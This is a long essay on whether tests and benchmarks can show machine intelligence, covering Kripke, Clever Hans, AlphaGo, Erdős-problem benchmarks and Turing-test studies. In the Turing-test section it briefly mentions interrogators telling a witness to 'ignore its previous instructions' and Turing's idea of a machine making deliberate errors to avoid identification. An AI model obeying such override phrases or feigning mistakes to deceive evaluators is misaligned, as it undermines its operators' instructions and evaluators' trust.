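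### Two ways to continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16

Most people continue the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, because each number is double the one before. But 31 is also a good answer. The same numbers come from marking points on a circle, joining every pair with a straight line, and counting the largest number of regions this can make inside the circle. One point gives one region, two points give two, and three, four, five and six points give 4, 8, 16 and 31.

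A new line that crosses no other line splits one region of the circle in two, and each crossing makes it split one more. The total number of regions is therefore 1, plus the number of lines, plus the number of crossings, as long as no three lines meet at the same point.

| Points | Lines | Crossings | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
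| 5 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 31 |

Someone who remembered this from a geometry class could answer 31 and lose the mark. Less natural rules will produce any other number. To make the sixth number *c*, take the *n*th number to be

2^(n−1) + (c − 32) × (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5)/120.

For the first five numbers, one of the brackets is zero, so the formula gives the doubling series. For the sixth, the five brackets multiply to 120 and the formula gives 32 + (*c* − 32), which is *c*. With *c* = 100, the series is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 100.

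A bare series therefore has no single right answer until someone adds a reason to prefer one rule. If the tester had asked how many regions six points make, 31 would be right whatever the tester expected, and a key that listed 32 would be wrong. The item still provides some information, since most people who write 32 have noticed the doubling and most who write 20 haven't, but it can't distinguish the geometer from someone who guessed.

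### Whether following a rule is only agreeing with other people

The philosopher Saul Kripke found a more radical problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to count in twos. When told to continue past 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists he is going on in the same way.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke turns this into a puzzle about addition. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she says 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so to be consistent she should answer 5.

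Every sum she has done fits both operations. She might say that she was following a rule, such as counting two heaps together, but she has only counted finitely many heaps, and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Her disposition to say 125 doesn't show that she ought to say it, because people are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums. Kripke takes Wittgenstein's solution to be that no fact about her alone makes 125 correct, and that other people count her as adding because her answers agree with theirs often enough.

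Kripke's sceptical argument can't show that fixed tests are worse than other ways of recognising intelligence, because it applies to every use of every word. If the sceptic is right, the woman's past sums don't settle the answer to her new one, and even arithmetic rests on agreement. That seems to support the definitional reading of the conformity objection. But Deutsch's past uses of "explains" would also fail to settle whether he is right to say that a new theory explains dark matter.

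Agreement with a community also differs from agreement with a tester. If an answer key gives 115 for 68 plus 57, a nine-year-old can use methods the tester accepts to show that the key is wrong. Many philosophers reject Kripke's sceptical argument, and Wittgenstein himself said the paradox rests on a misunderstanding.

A common reply to such puzzles is that simpler rules are better, and "plus" is simpler than "quus". Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what the woman meant, but his sceptic denies that there is any fact about what she meant. The reply is a better defence of number series tests, which rely on Occam's razor, as Legg and Hutter noted. Doubling is simpler than counting regions. Simplicity can depend on the language used to state the rules, as it depends on the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure, but only an odd language would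 make the region rule shorter.

Hector Zenil of King's College London has tried to avoid relying on people's expectations by basing a test on simplicity. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he complains that Chollet's grid puzzles require a system "to behave as a human". In his own test, a system must produce a compressed description of some data and use it to make predictions. The language models he tested did worse as the problems became more complex, and newer versions did worse than older ones, which he attributes to developers tuning them for human-centred tests. Zenil's standard is less narrow than an answer key based on what an intelligent person would say, but it is still a standard, and the geometer who answered 31 would presumably fail it.

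### How a fool would sort

The best-known story about a flawed answer key comes from research among the Kpelle, a rice-farming people in Liberia. *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971) compared adults with different amounts of contact with Western ways. Its "tribal adults" were farmers aged eighteen to fifty who couldn't read and knew at most a few words of marketplace English.

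Joseph Glick, one of the researchers, told the story in a 1975 chapter on cognitive development across cultures. The researchers gave people twenty familiar objects and expected them to make four piles, such as one of foods and another of tools. People instead made pairs, such as a knife with an orange because the knife cuts the orange, and explained that a wise man would do it this way. When an exasperated experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it, they made the four piles the researchers had expected.

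Glick tells the story in a few sentences and doesn't say how many people the experimenter asked, so it is better to treat it as an anecdote. Retellings often treat it as a result and credit it to the 1971 book. If it happened as Glick describes, the participants could produce the expected sorting and thought it foolish. A score based on the four piles would have counted their opinion about sensible sorting as a lack of ability.

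Firmer evidence for this comes from Scribner (1974), *Developmental Aspects of Categorized Recall in a West African Society*, which reported that people who had been to school or had other modern influences preferred to sort by category, while other groups sorted in other ways. When recalling the material, all of them used their own groupings to order what they remembered, so the unexpected groupings reflected a real way of organising things. Scoring the sorting task alone by category would have shown only who had picked up the habits of school.

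### The student with the barometer

In *Angels on a Pin*, the physics teacher Calandra makes the same complaint about examinations. A student has to explain in an exam how to find the height of a tall building using a barometer. His teacher wants him to measure the air pressure at the top and the bottom and calculate the height from the difference. The student writes that he would lower the barometer from the roof on a rope and then measure the rope.

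Alexander Calandra, called in as referee, gives the student six minutes to try again and warns him that the answer must show some knowledge of physics. The student proposes dropping the barometer from the roof, timing the fall and using the formula for falling bodies. He gets almost full credit. He then offers several more methods, including giving the barometer to the building's superintendent in exchange for the height.

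Calandra's story is probably a fable. He wrote it in the first person, and some reprints present it as a real event, but he names neither the student nor the college. He advocated unconventional teaching and first published the story in 1961, in a book for teachers of elementary science and mathematics. When the *Saturday Review* printed it in December 1968, the subtitle was "A Modern Parable". In that version, the student mocks America's "Sputnik-panicked" classrooms. Earlier printings lack this passage, and an editor may have added it. Later versions on the internet name the student as Niels Bohr, but there is no good evidence for this. Calandra may have based the story on a real exam, but it can't serve as evidence of how examiners treat original students.

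Calandra's barometer story is more favorable to testing than the people who retell it usually notice. The student proposed lowering the barometer from the roof on a rope and measuring the rope. This would give the right height, so he did what the question asked, but it gave the teacher almost no reason to believe that he knew physics. When Calandra asked for any method that used physics, he accepted one that the teacher hadn't expected and learned what the exam was meant to find out. He improved the test by specifying more carefully what an answer had to show and restricting the method less.

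### Winning with a move nobody expected

Games separate right answers from expected ones more clearly, because players and testers can agree on who won without agreeing on how to play. On 10 March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second game of its match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Its 37th move was on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. David Silver, who led the project, said AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play there.

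AlphaGo could make that estimate because DeepMind had first trained it to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from human games. It then played against versions of itself, and only winning counted. If DeepMind had scored it by how often it matched professionals' moves, move 37 would have counted as an error. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

A win doesn't show which of the winner's moves were good, and rarity doesn't make a move good. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo had also estimated to have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being chosen. The program then played badly and resigned.

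In two essays from October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explained how someone can judge play they couldn't have predicted. He argued that if he could foresee every move of a stronger chess player, he could play just as well by making those moves himself. So he can't foresee them all, but he can still predict with confidence that she will beat him, because he knows what she is trying to do and that she is good at it.

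Yudkowsky also explained why being surprising isn't enough. Imagine an opponent who picks each move at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would have given to the stronger player's options. Its moves would surprise him just as much, but he would expect to beat it. The stronger player's surprising moves keep leading to a win, which a tester can check knowing only the rules.

The objection's third step, that a high score shows only that the responses met the tester's expectations, therefore confuses expectations about what counts as a right answer with expectations about how to reach one. AlphaGo won by the organisers' definition of a win, but it beat Lee in a way that almost nobody expected. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes finding good means to an end can count that as evidence of intelligence. Deutsch would say, as he does about chess programs, that AlphaGo could not have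 decided to do anything else.

### Problems without an answer key

Unsolved problems in mathematics are harder for critics to dismiss than chess or Go, because nobody knows the answer when the test begins. Critics may doubt that the two games tell us much about thinking, since their rules for success are so clear.

On 1 September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a benchmark made entirely of unsolved problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, picking ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step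 of a proof. The checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement that Epoch supplied and adds no assumptions.

Each system got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of work. A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released solved 2 of the 68. Two earlier OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none.

One of Astra's two solutions contradicted what the people who posed the problem had believed. Problem 74 concerns infinite networks of points joined by lines, coloured so that joined points never share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could come as close as anyone liked to needing only two colours and still need infinitely many. Astra proved that once a network is close enough, three colours always suffice. Further attempts produced five more disproofs. The checker accepted all six, and Adamczewski and Bloom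 think, after a first look, that they contain three distinct arguments.

Astra also disproved Problem 1, a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the series that opened this section. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number is somewhat smaller than doubling would make it, but Erdős conjectured that it could never be smaller by more than some fixed factor. Astra showed that it can be smaller by any factor, if the set is big enough.

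This solution earned Astra no credit on the benchmark because it cost $405. The scoring rule leaves out other good work too. A system may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, in an 18-page proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A system also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians would often regard that as enough to end work on it. A mathematician reading the work could give credit for it, just as someone judging Deutsch's chemist could give credit for the residue.

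A score of 2 out of 68 is therefore weak evidence of what the system can't do. Epoch AI got Astra to solve 5 of the problems across all its attempts, with bigger budgets and varied setups, at a total cost of more than $220,000. By 29 October, Epoch's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved, many by a different OpenAI model.

### A solution that led somewhere

A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but it takes longer to find out whether the proof contains a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solving even a famous problem may take only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

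Erdős Problem 1196, an encouraging case, is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi considered the sum of 1/(n log n) over every number *n* in such a set. They conjectured in 1966 that if all the members are larger than some number *x*, the sum is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. The best earlier upper bound, from 2023, was about 40 percent too high, according to Heise's *Creative solution*.

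Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reported that the model found a proof in about 80 minutes. People working on the problem had usually begun by restating it in terms of probability. Nature reported that the model kept to the original terms, but that its proof still linked whole numbers to probability. The mathematician Terence Tao thought this link could matter well beyond the problem.

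Mathematicians have since shown that he was right. Tao's *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026) announces a paper he wrote with seven others, including Price, to work out what the model had found. They used the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and give a short new proof of a well-known theorem about primitive sets. Nobody had put those results into a scoring rule. Their value as evidence comes from what experts could do with the proof after reading it, the sort of judgement Deutsch accepts.

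Other results look less original once people examine them. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of Astra's celebrated proofs, in group theory, combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the later paper called it "creative and at the same time elementary". So the number of decades a problem has been open is a poor measure of how much invention its solution took. This doesn't show that the system wasn't thinking, since plenty of good human mathematics also combines published ideas.

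### How far anyone has checked OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) because of a sign error in an argument that two other papers relied on. It also revised fourteen others. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

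Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the number of withdrawals was still three by 29 November. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Specialists have been slow to review the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said he looked at thirty in his own area, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

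Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the original problem meant. If a definition let 1 count as a prime number, for example, a flawless proof might establish the wrong theorem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (10 October 2026) that nobody had yet confirmed this match for OpenAI's results.

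The risk of mistranslation varies with the statement. The release's most spectacular claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Leech and his co-authors point out that the claim's formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. An outsider has also repeated the check. The risk is much higher for OpenAI's separate solution, from September, of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A Cambridge team found that the solution's Lean code didn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code does solve the problem, in which case the model may have produced two different proofs.

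OpenAI's release is also harder to interpret as a measure of ability than Epoch's much smaller test. OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported on 372, of which the model fully solved 63 percent. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems attempted. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, because without them nobody can tell which kinds of problem the model can't solve. Epoch's failures are public because Bloom chose the problems before any system tried them. Deutsch prefers to judge achievements after they happen, but anyone who does so usually sees only those that a company chose to announce.

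### What remains when the tester chooses the problem

The second premise of the conformity objection was that testers can draw only on what they already know, expect or value. Bloom's 68 problems were unsolved, so he didn't know the answers, and the checker would accept a proof even if it contradicted the answer he or Erdős expected. But he did choose problems he valued. Adamczewski and Bloom call the choice "very personal and subjective", and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets in which all the sums of pairs are different), a favourite topic of Bloom's.

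Because Bloom chose the problems, a system that is good at Sidon sets will do better on his list than on a geometer's, which makes the score weaker evidence of mathematical ability in general. But Bloom's tastes don't affect whether a proof is correct. So part of the evidential reading still holds, but the definitional reading gets no support.

Proving an expected answer can take great intelligence. In 1936 Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Szemerédi proved it in 1975, and Erdős paid him a $1,000 prize. Szemerédi had confirmed the answer that others expected to their own question, but it would be unreasonable to say that he had shown only conformity.

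A stronger complaint is that solving problems is only part of what mathematicians do. Adamczewski and Bloom write that their benchmark measures "the ability to solve problems, not to find them", and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his work finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. A system that solved all 68 problems might never come up with one worth adding to such a list. Deutsch makes a similar point about choosing one's own problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom make it as people who build fixed tests.

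There may already be some evidence on this. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that certain questions in OpenAI's release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't reply when the magazine asked. Even if the mathematicians are right, a program can generate any number of new questions, so it would be more interesting to know whether it can pick good ones. Mathematicians often need years to find out which questions were good.

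### A test that requires the unexplained

In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test that seems to reverse the usual practice of rewarding expected answers, because a machine passes only if its makers cannot explain how it produced its output. They named it the Lovelace test after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

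A machine passes if its designers can't explain how it produced some output, even when they have time to investigate and can use everything they know about its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. The output must come from a process the machine can repeat, not from a hardware fault. BRUTUS, a story-writing program that Bringsjord and Ferrucci built, might impress a reader with its stories, but it fails because they could trace each story back to the parts of the program they had written to produce it.

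The test doesn't require the machine to match an expected answer, so in that sense it escapes the objection. But it depends on what a particular group of people can explain. Suppose a program passes on Monday, and on Tuesday its designers discover how it produced the output. It now fails, though nothing in the program has changed. Turing described this dependence on the observer in 1948.

Language models make the difficulty acute. OpenAI's engineers can describe in general terms how they trained GPT-5.4 Pro and how it generates text, but they can't trace the proof of Problem 1196 back through billions of numbers to show why the model took that route. If the general description counts as an explanation, the model fails the test, and perhaps every designed machine will too. If only the detailed one counts, the model passes, but it would also pass with a dull limerick or a wrong sum, since its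 makers can't trace those either. The test as Bringsjord and his colleagues defined it doesn't measure whether the output is any good. This matters because a player can be hard to predict or explain and still play terribly, as Yudkowsky's random chess player does.

In 2014, Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a revised version called Lovelace 2.0. A human judge asks for a particular kind of thing, such as a story, and sets conditions for it. A second person checks that the conditions are realistic for an average human. The machine passes if the judge is satisfied with the result. The revision lets the judge distinguish a good story from a bad one, but the standard is what the judge wanted.

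## Whether behaviour alone can show intelligence

If a pupil copies her neighbour's answers, an examiner who sees only the two papers can't tell who did the work. So even when a test has objectively right answers, someone may pass it without the ability it is meant to measure. The best-known investigation of whether this had happened involved a horse, although critics often suspect it of machines too.

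### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, spent years teaching his horse Hans to read, count and do arithmetic. By 1904 Hans was famous for tapping out answers with a hoof. Few people suspected a trick, because he could often answer strangers too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him that autumn and described the results in *The Horse of Mr. von Osten* (1911).

Pfungst tested the horse Hans on each kind of question both with a questioner who knew the answer and with one who didn't. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in his ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could have known the total. They then repeated the test knowing the answer.

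| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 right | 8% of 49 right |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

To find out how the answers reached Hans, Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89 percent of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't. Smaller blinders had given unclear results because Hans strained to see round them. Von Osten had counted the doubtful trials as blind ones, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual help. Pfungst eventually found that questioners, without knowing it, leaned forward a little to watch the hoof and straightened very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped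 tapping when they straightened.

Hans is a very good example of conformity, since he gave his questioners the answers they expected without being able to work out any of them. Pfungst could discover this only because a child who could add, unlike Hans, would have given the right total even if nobody else in the courtyard knew it. The definitional reading of the conformity objection, on which a score is nothing but agreement with the tester, can't account for that difference. Pfungst treated the charge of conformity as a prediction that the horse would fail when the questioner didn't know the answer, and the prediction could have turned out wrong.

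Hans also had a real ability to notice movements so small that the people making them were unaware of them. His score measured this ability quite well, but people mistook it for arithmetic. Disputes about AI benchmarks are often similar, in that people agree a high-scoring model has some ability but disagree about what it is. A program answering typed questions can't read anyone's posture, but it can pick up the expected answers in other ways, such as from test questions in its training data.

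### Passing for a person

In 1950, Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to pass for the human. The machine does well if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. The test is only partly fixed, because Turing defined success but left the questions to the interrogator. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing compared a version without the second human to an oral examination, because an examiner who can ask follow-up questions may discover that a candidate has learned an answer "parrot fashion".

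Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a separate forecast, not part of the test, though people often treat it as the pass mark.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a three-party Turing test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was human and why. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background information. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.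 The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine to be the human in the 1,023 games.

| System | With the persona | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Random guessing by bored interrogators can't explain this, since it would have given every system about 50 percent, and interrogators usually recognised ELIZA as a machine. The result appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 19 May 2026, according to Geekweek's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga*. A smaller study in Finnish that month, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), also reported a pass, although only 36 people completed it.

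But the scores are a strange measure of intelligence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though few people who have used both would call them equally intelligent. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was told to act like a particular sort of young person, which presumably didn't double its ability to reason. Interrogators mostly based their verdicts on style and the flow of the conversation, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games. Not knowing something was one of the more accurate reasons for judging a witness to be human. Turing foresaw this problem, and expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid being identified.

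How people played also limits what a pass can show. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games. They did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and thinks we should ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests with many judges. Jones and Bergen's results are good evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short, friendly chat. That is a considerable ability, and a worrying one if a fraudster uses the model, but it isn't the general intelligence that Turing's readers have usually had in mind.

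### The seagull test

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the Turing test could detect only human intelligence. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone knows. Two philosophers there struggle to define flight, since a thrown pebble moves through the air and a balloon stays up. They settle instead on a test in which they watch a seagull and a machine on two radar screens, and agree that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which.

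French compared the Turing test to a test for flight that only things that move just like a seagull can pass. Anything that passes can fly, but a helicopter, a bat or a jumbo jet would fail because it moves differently. Similarly, French thought that an intelligent being which had not lived a human life would always fail the Turing test. An interrogator could first ask a number of ordinary people how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a glamorous film star, and then ask the candidate the same questions. People's answers come from a lifetime of half-noticed associations between sounds and things, and French doubted that anyone could program these into a machine that hadn't had the same experiences.

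His conclusion that failing the test shows little looks right, and the persona results support it. Interrogators usually identified GPT-4.5 as a machine when it had no persona to play, but this is weak evidence that it lacks intelligence, just as a helicopter's failure on the islanders' radar test is weak evidence that it can't fly.

French's doubts about whether a machine could pass have held up less well, because language models pick up many human associations from human writing. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including word association. Judges tried to tell the two apart in 72,191 short tests, and the researchers report that the gap between AI systems and people is narrowing. If a machine can absorb human associations without living a human life, then passing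 doesn't even show that it has a human sort of mind.

### A machine that stores every conversation

French accepted that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block had already denied this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), using the example of an imaginary machine that would pass without reasoning.

Block supposes that the test lasts an hour. Two people can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. When the interrogator types a first message, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with that message and types the next line. After each further message, it looks for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far. It will answer sensibly whatever anyone says to it. Yet Block thought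 it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, since it only looks things up and the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

Even for a short exchange, the list would be too long to store. The median game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages, so suppose the interrogator types four messages of 50 characters each, or 200 characters in all. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, which means the number of plausible texts doubles with each extra letter. The interrogator could then plausibly type about 2^200, or 1.6 × 10^60, different texts, and the machine needs a reply ready for each. This count leaves out nonsense, which the machine would be unable to answer. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, so even if the machine could store a whole reply in a single atom, it would need more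 than ten billion Earths.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied to the objection that a machine could pass a Turing test using stored answers. In an interactive proof, one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. If a cheat has an even chance of surviving each question, the chance of surviving twenty is less than one in a million. This is not proof in the strict sense, but further doubt would be unreasonable. Shieber argued that a Turing test works the same way. Any machine that could physically exist can store replies to only a tiny fraction of possible conversations, so if it keeps answering sensibly, it is almost certainly working the replies out.

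Language models are certainly too small to store a list of whole conversations like Block's. The 405 billion numbers in LLaMa-3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual precision, enough for some 16 billion replies of 50 characters. The model was therefore not looking up conversations in such a list when it played Jones and Bergen's games.

Shieber's argument depends on interrogators being hard to predict, but real ones often aren't. Someone who opens with "hi, how's it going" and then asks about the weather follows one of the few paths that even a modest list could cover. ELIZA, which used simple rules and understood nothing, still fooled interrogators in 23 percent of games. The statistical case is therefore much stronger for an aggressive interrogator than for a friendly one.

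Block knew that nobody could build his machine, but he didn't think this mattered, because he was asking what intelligence is. If a machine could behave intelligently in every conversation and still lack intelligence, then intelligence isn't the same thing as a capacity for such behaviour. Shieber's reply doesn't refute this argument, because to infer intelligence from behaviour he also has to assume that the machine isn't astronomically large, which is a fact about what is inside it. Legg and Hutter would disagree with Block, since their measure gives a high score to anything that performs well, including a giant lookup table.

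Shieber's argument is the more useful of the two for judging an actual system, but it rules out only one way of passing without intelligence, which is storing every answer. A machine that can't do that must exploit some pattern that connects questions with answers, as Hans did with his questioners' posture, and we can't tell from the machine's size which pattern it is using.

### Right answers with the wrong rule

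One way to learn what rule a model used is to ask it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in a group led by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, did this with three language models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the style of Chollet's coloured grids. Each puzzle concerns a simple idea such as "inside and outside", and its designers meant it to be easy for people. The models saw each grid as rows of digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. They had to produce the transformed grid and state the rule in words.

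Team members read the rules and sorted them into three groups. Intended rules captured the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind, unintended rules fitted all the worked examples but missed that idea, and incorrect rules didn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, where digits stood for colours, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the digits that occurred least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of which digits happened to be assigned to which colours.

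| Solver | Puzzles answered correctly | Correct answers with an unintended rule | Correct answers with an incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

Judged by its answers alone, o3 did slightly better than people on these puzzles. But more than a quarter of its right answers came with a rule that failed to capture the idea behind the puzzle, compared with about 7 percent of people's right answers.

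The comparison has some weaknesses. The people came from an earlier study and saw coloured pictures, so no digits could mislead them. The team couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct answers. Two team members who sorted the same rules agreed about 85 percent of the time. A model might also state a rule that it hadn't used to solve the puzzle. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90 percent of cases. That makes the rules reasonable evidence, but a model could still have solved a puzzle one way and described another way that gives the same grid. The models were also inconsistent. When the team ran some of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same group every time in only 54 to 56 percent of cases.

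The models also made the opposite mistake when they saw the puzzles as pictures. In this format, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles but got only 29 percent of the grids right. It often understood what to do but misread the size of the grid or put something in the wrong place. Scoring only the final grid therefore understated o3's ability to find the intended rules when the puzzles were pictures and overstated it in the other format.

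### When an unintended rule is a shortcut

Using an unintended rule is not always cheating. The geometer who continued 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 31 used one, and so did the Kpelle farmers who paired the knife with the orange. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider unintended rules incorrect, and call them mismatches with the rules that the designers intended.

Beger and colleagues' published percentages imply that o3 produced the right grid about 96 percent of the time when it stated the intended rule, and about 55 percent of the time when it stated an unintended one. This gap alone doesn't show that the unintended rules were worse, because the designers made the answer key by applying the intended rule. Any rule that disagreed with the key would lose marks, however sensible it was.

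A better check is to change something that shouldn't matter. The digits assigned to the colours are arbitrary, so someone who has understood the middle-colour puzzle will give the same answer after the digits are shuffled. Claude's rule would often give a different answer, which makes it a shortcut regardless of what the designer had in mind.

Beger and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the original ARC puzzles, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". GPT-5.2 solved 77 and 81 percent of the puzzles in two runs with digits, and 63 and 67 percent with symbols. The change works rather like Pfungst's blinders, since it removes a cue that the solver shouldn't need. But Hans was nearly helpless without his cue, while GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles. The experiment was preliminary, and part of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format.

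Some unintended rules still work after this kind of change. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini erased cells that touched an empty region running to the edge of the grid. The team counted this as a stand-in for the real idea. But a mathematician might well define "outside" as whatever can reach the edge without crossing a wall, and that definition would still work if the colours were carefully shuffled. Gemini's rule would fail on a thick shape outside the wall, because it would leave the cells in the middle that touch no empty space. If someone fixed that, it would be hard to say what was wrong with the rule, except that the designer had thought of the idea differently.

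New cases can often show whether a system has solved a problem or found a shortcut. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles of this type and used it to make 1,600, each with ten test grids instead of the usual three. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent. A tester who had used only one grid per puzzle would have credited the model with many rules it couldn't apply reliably.

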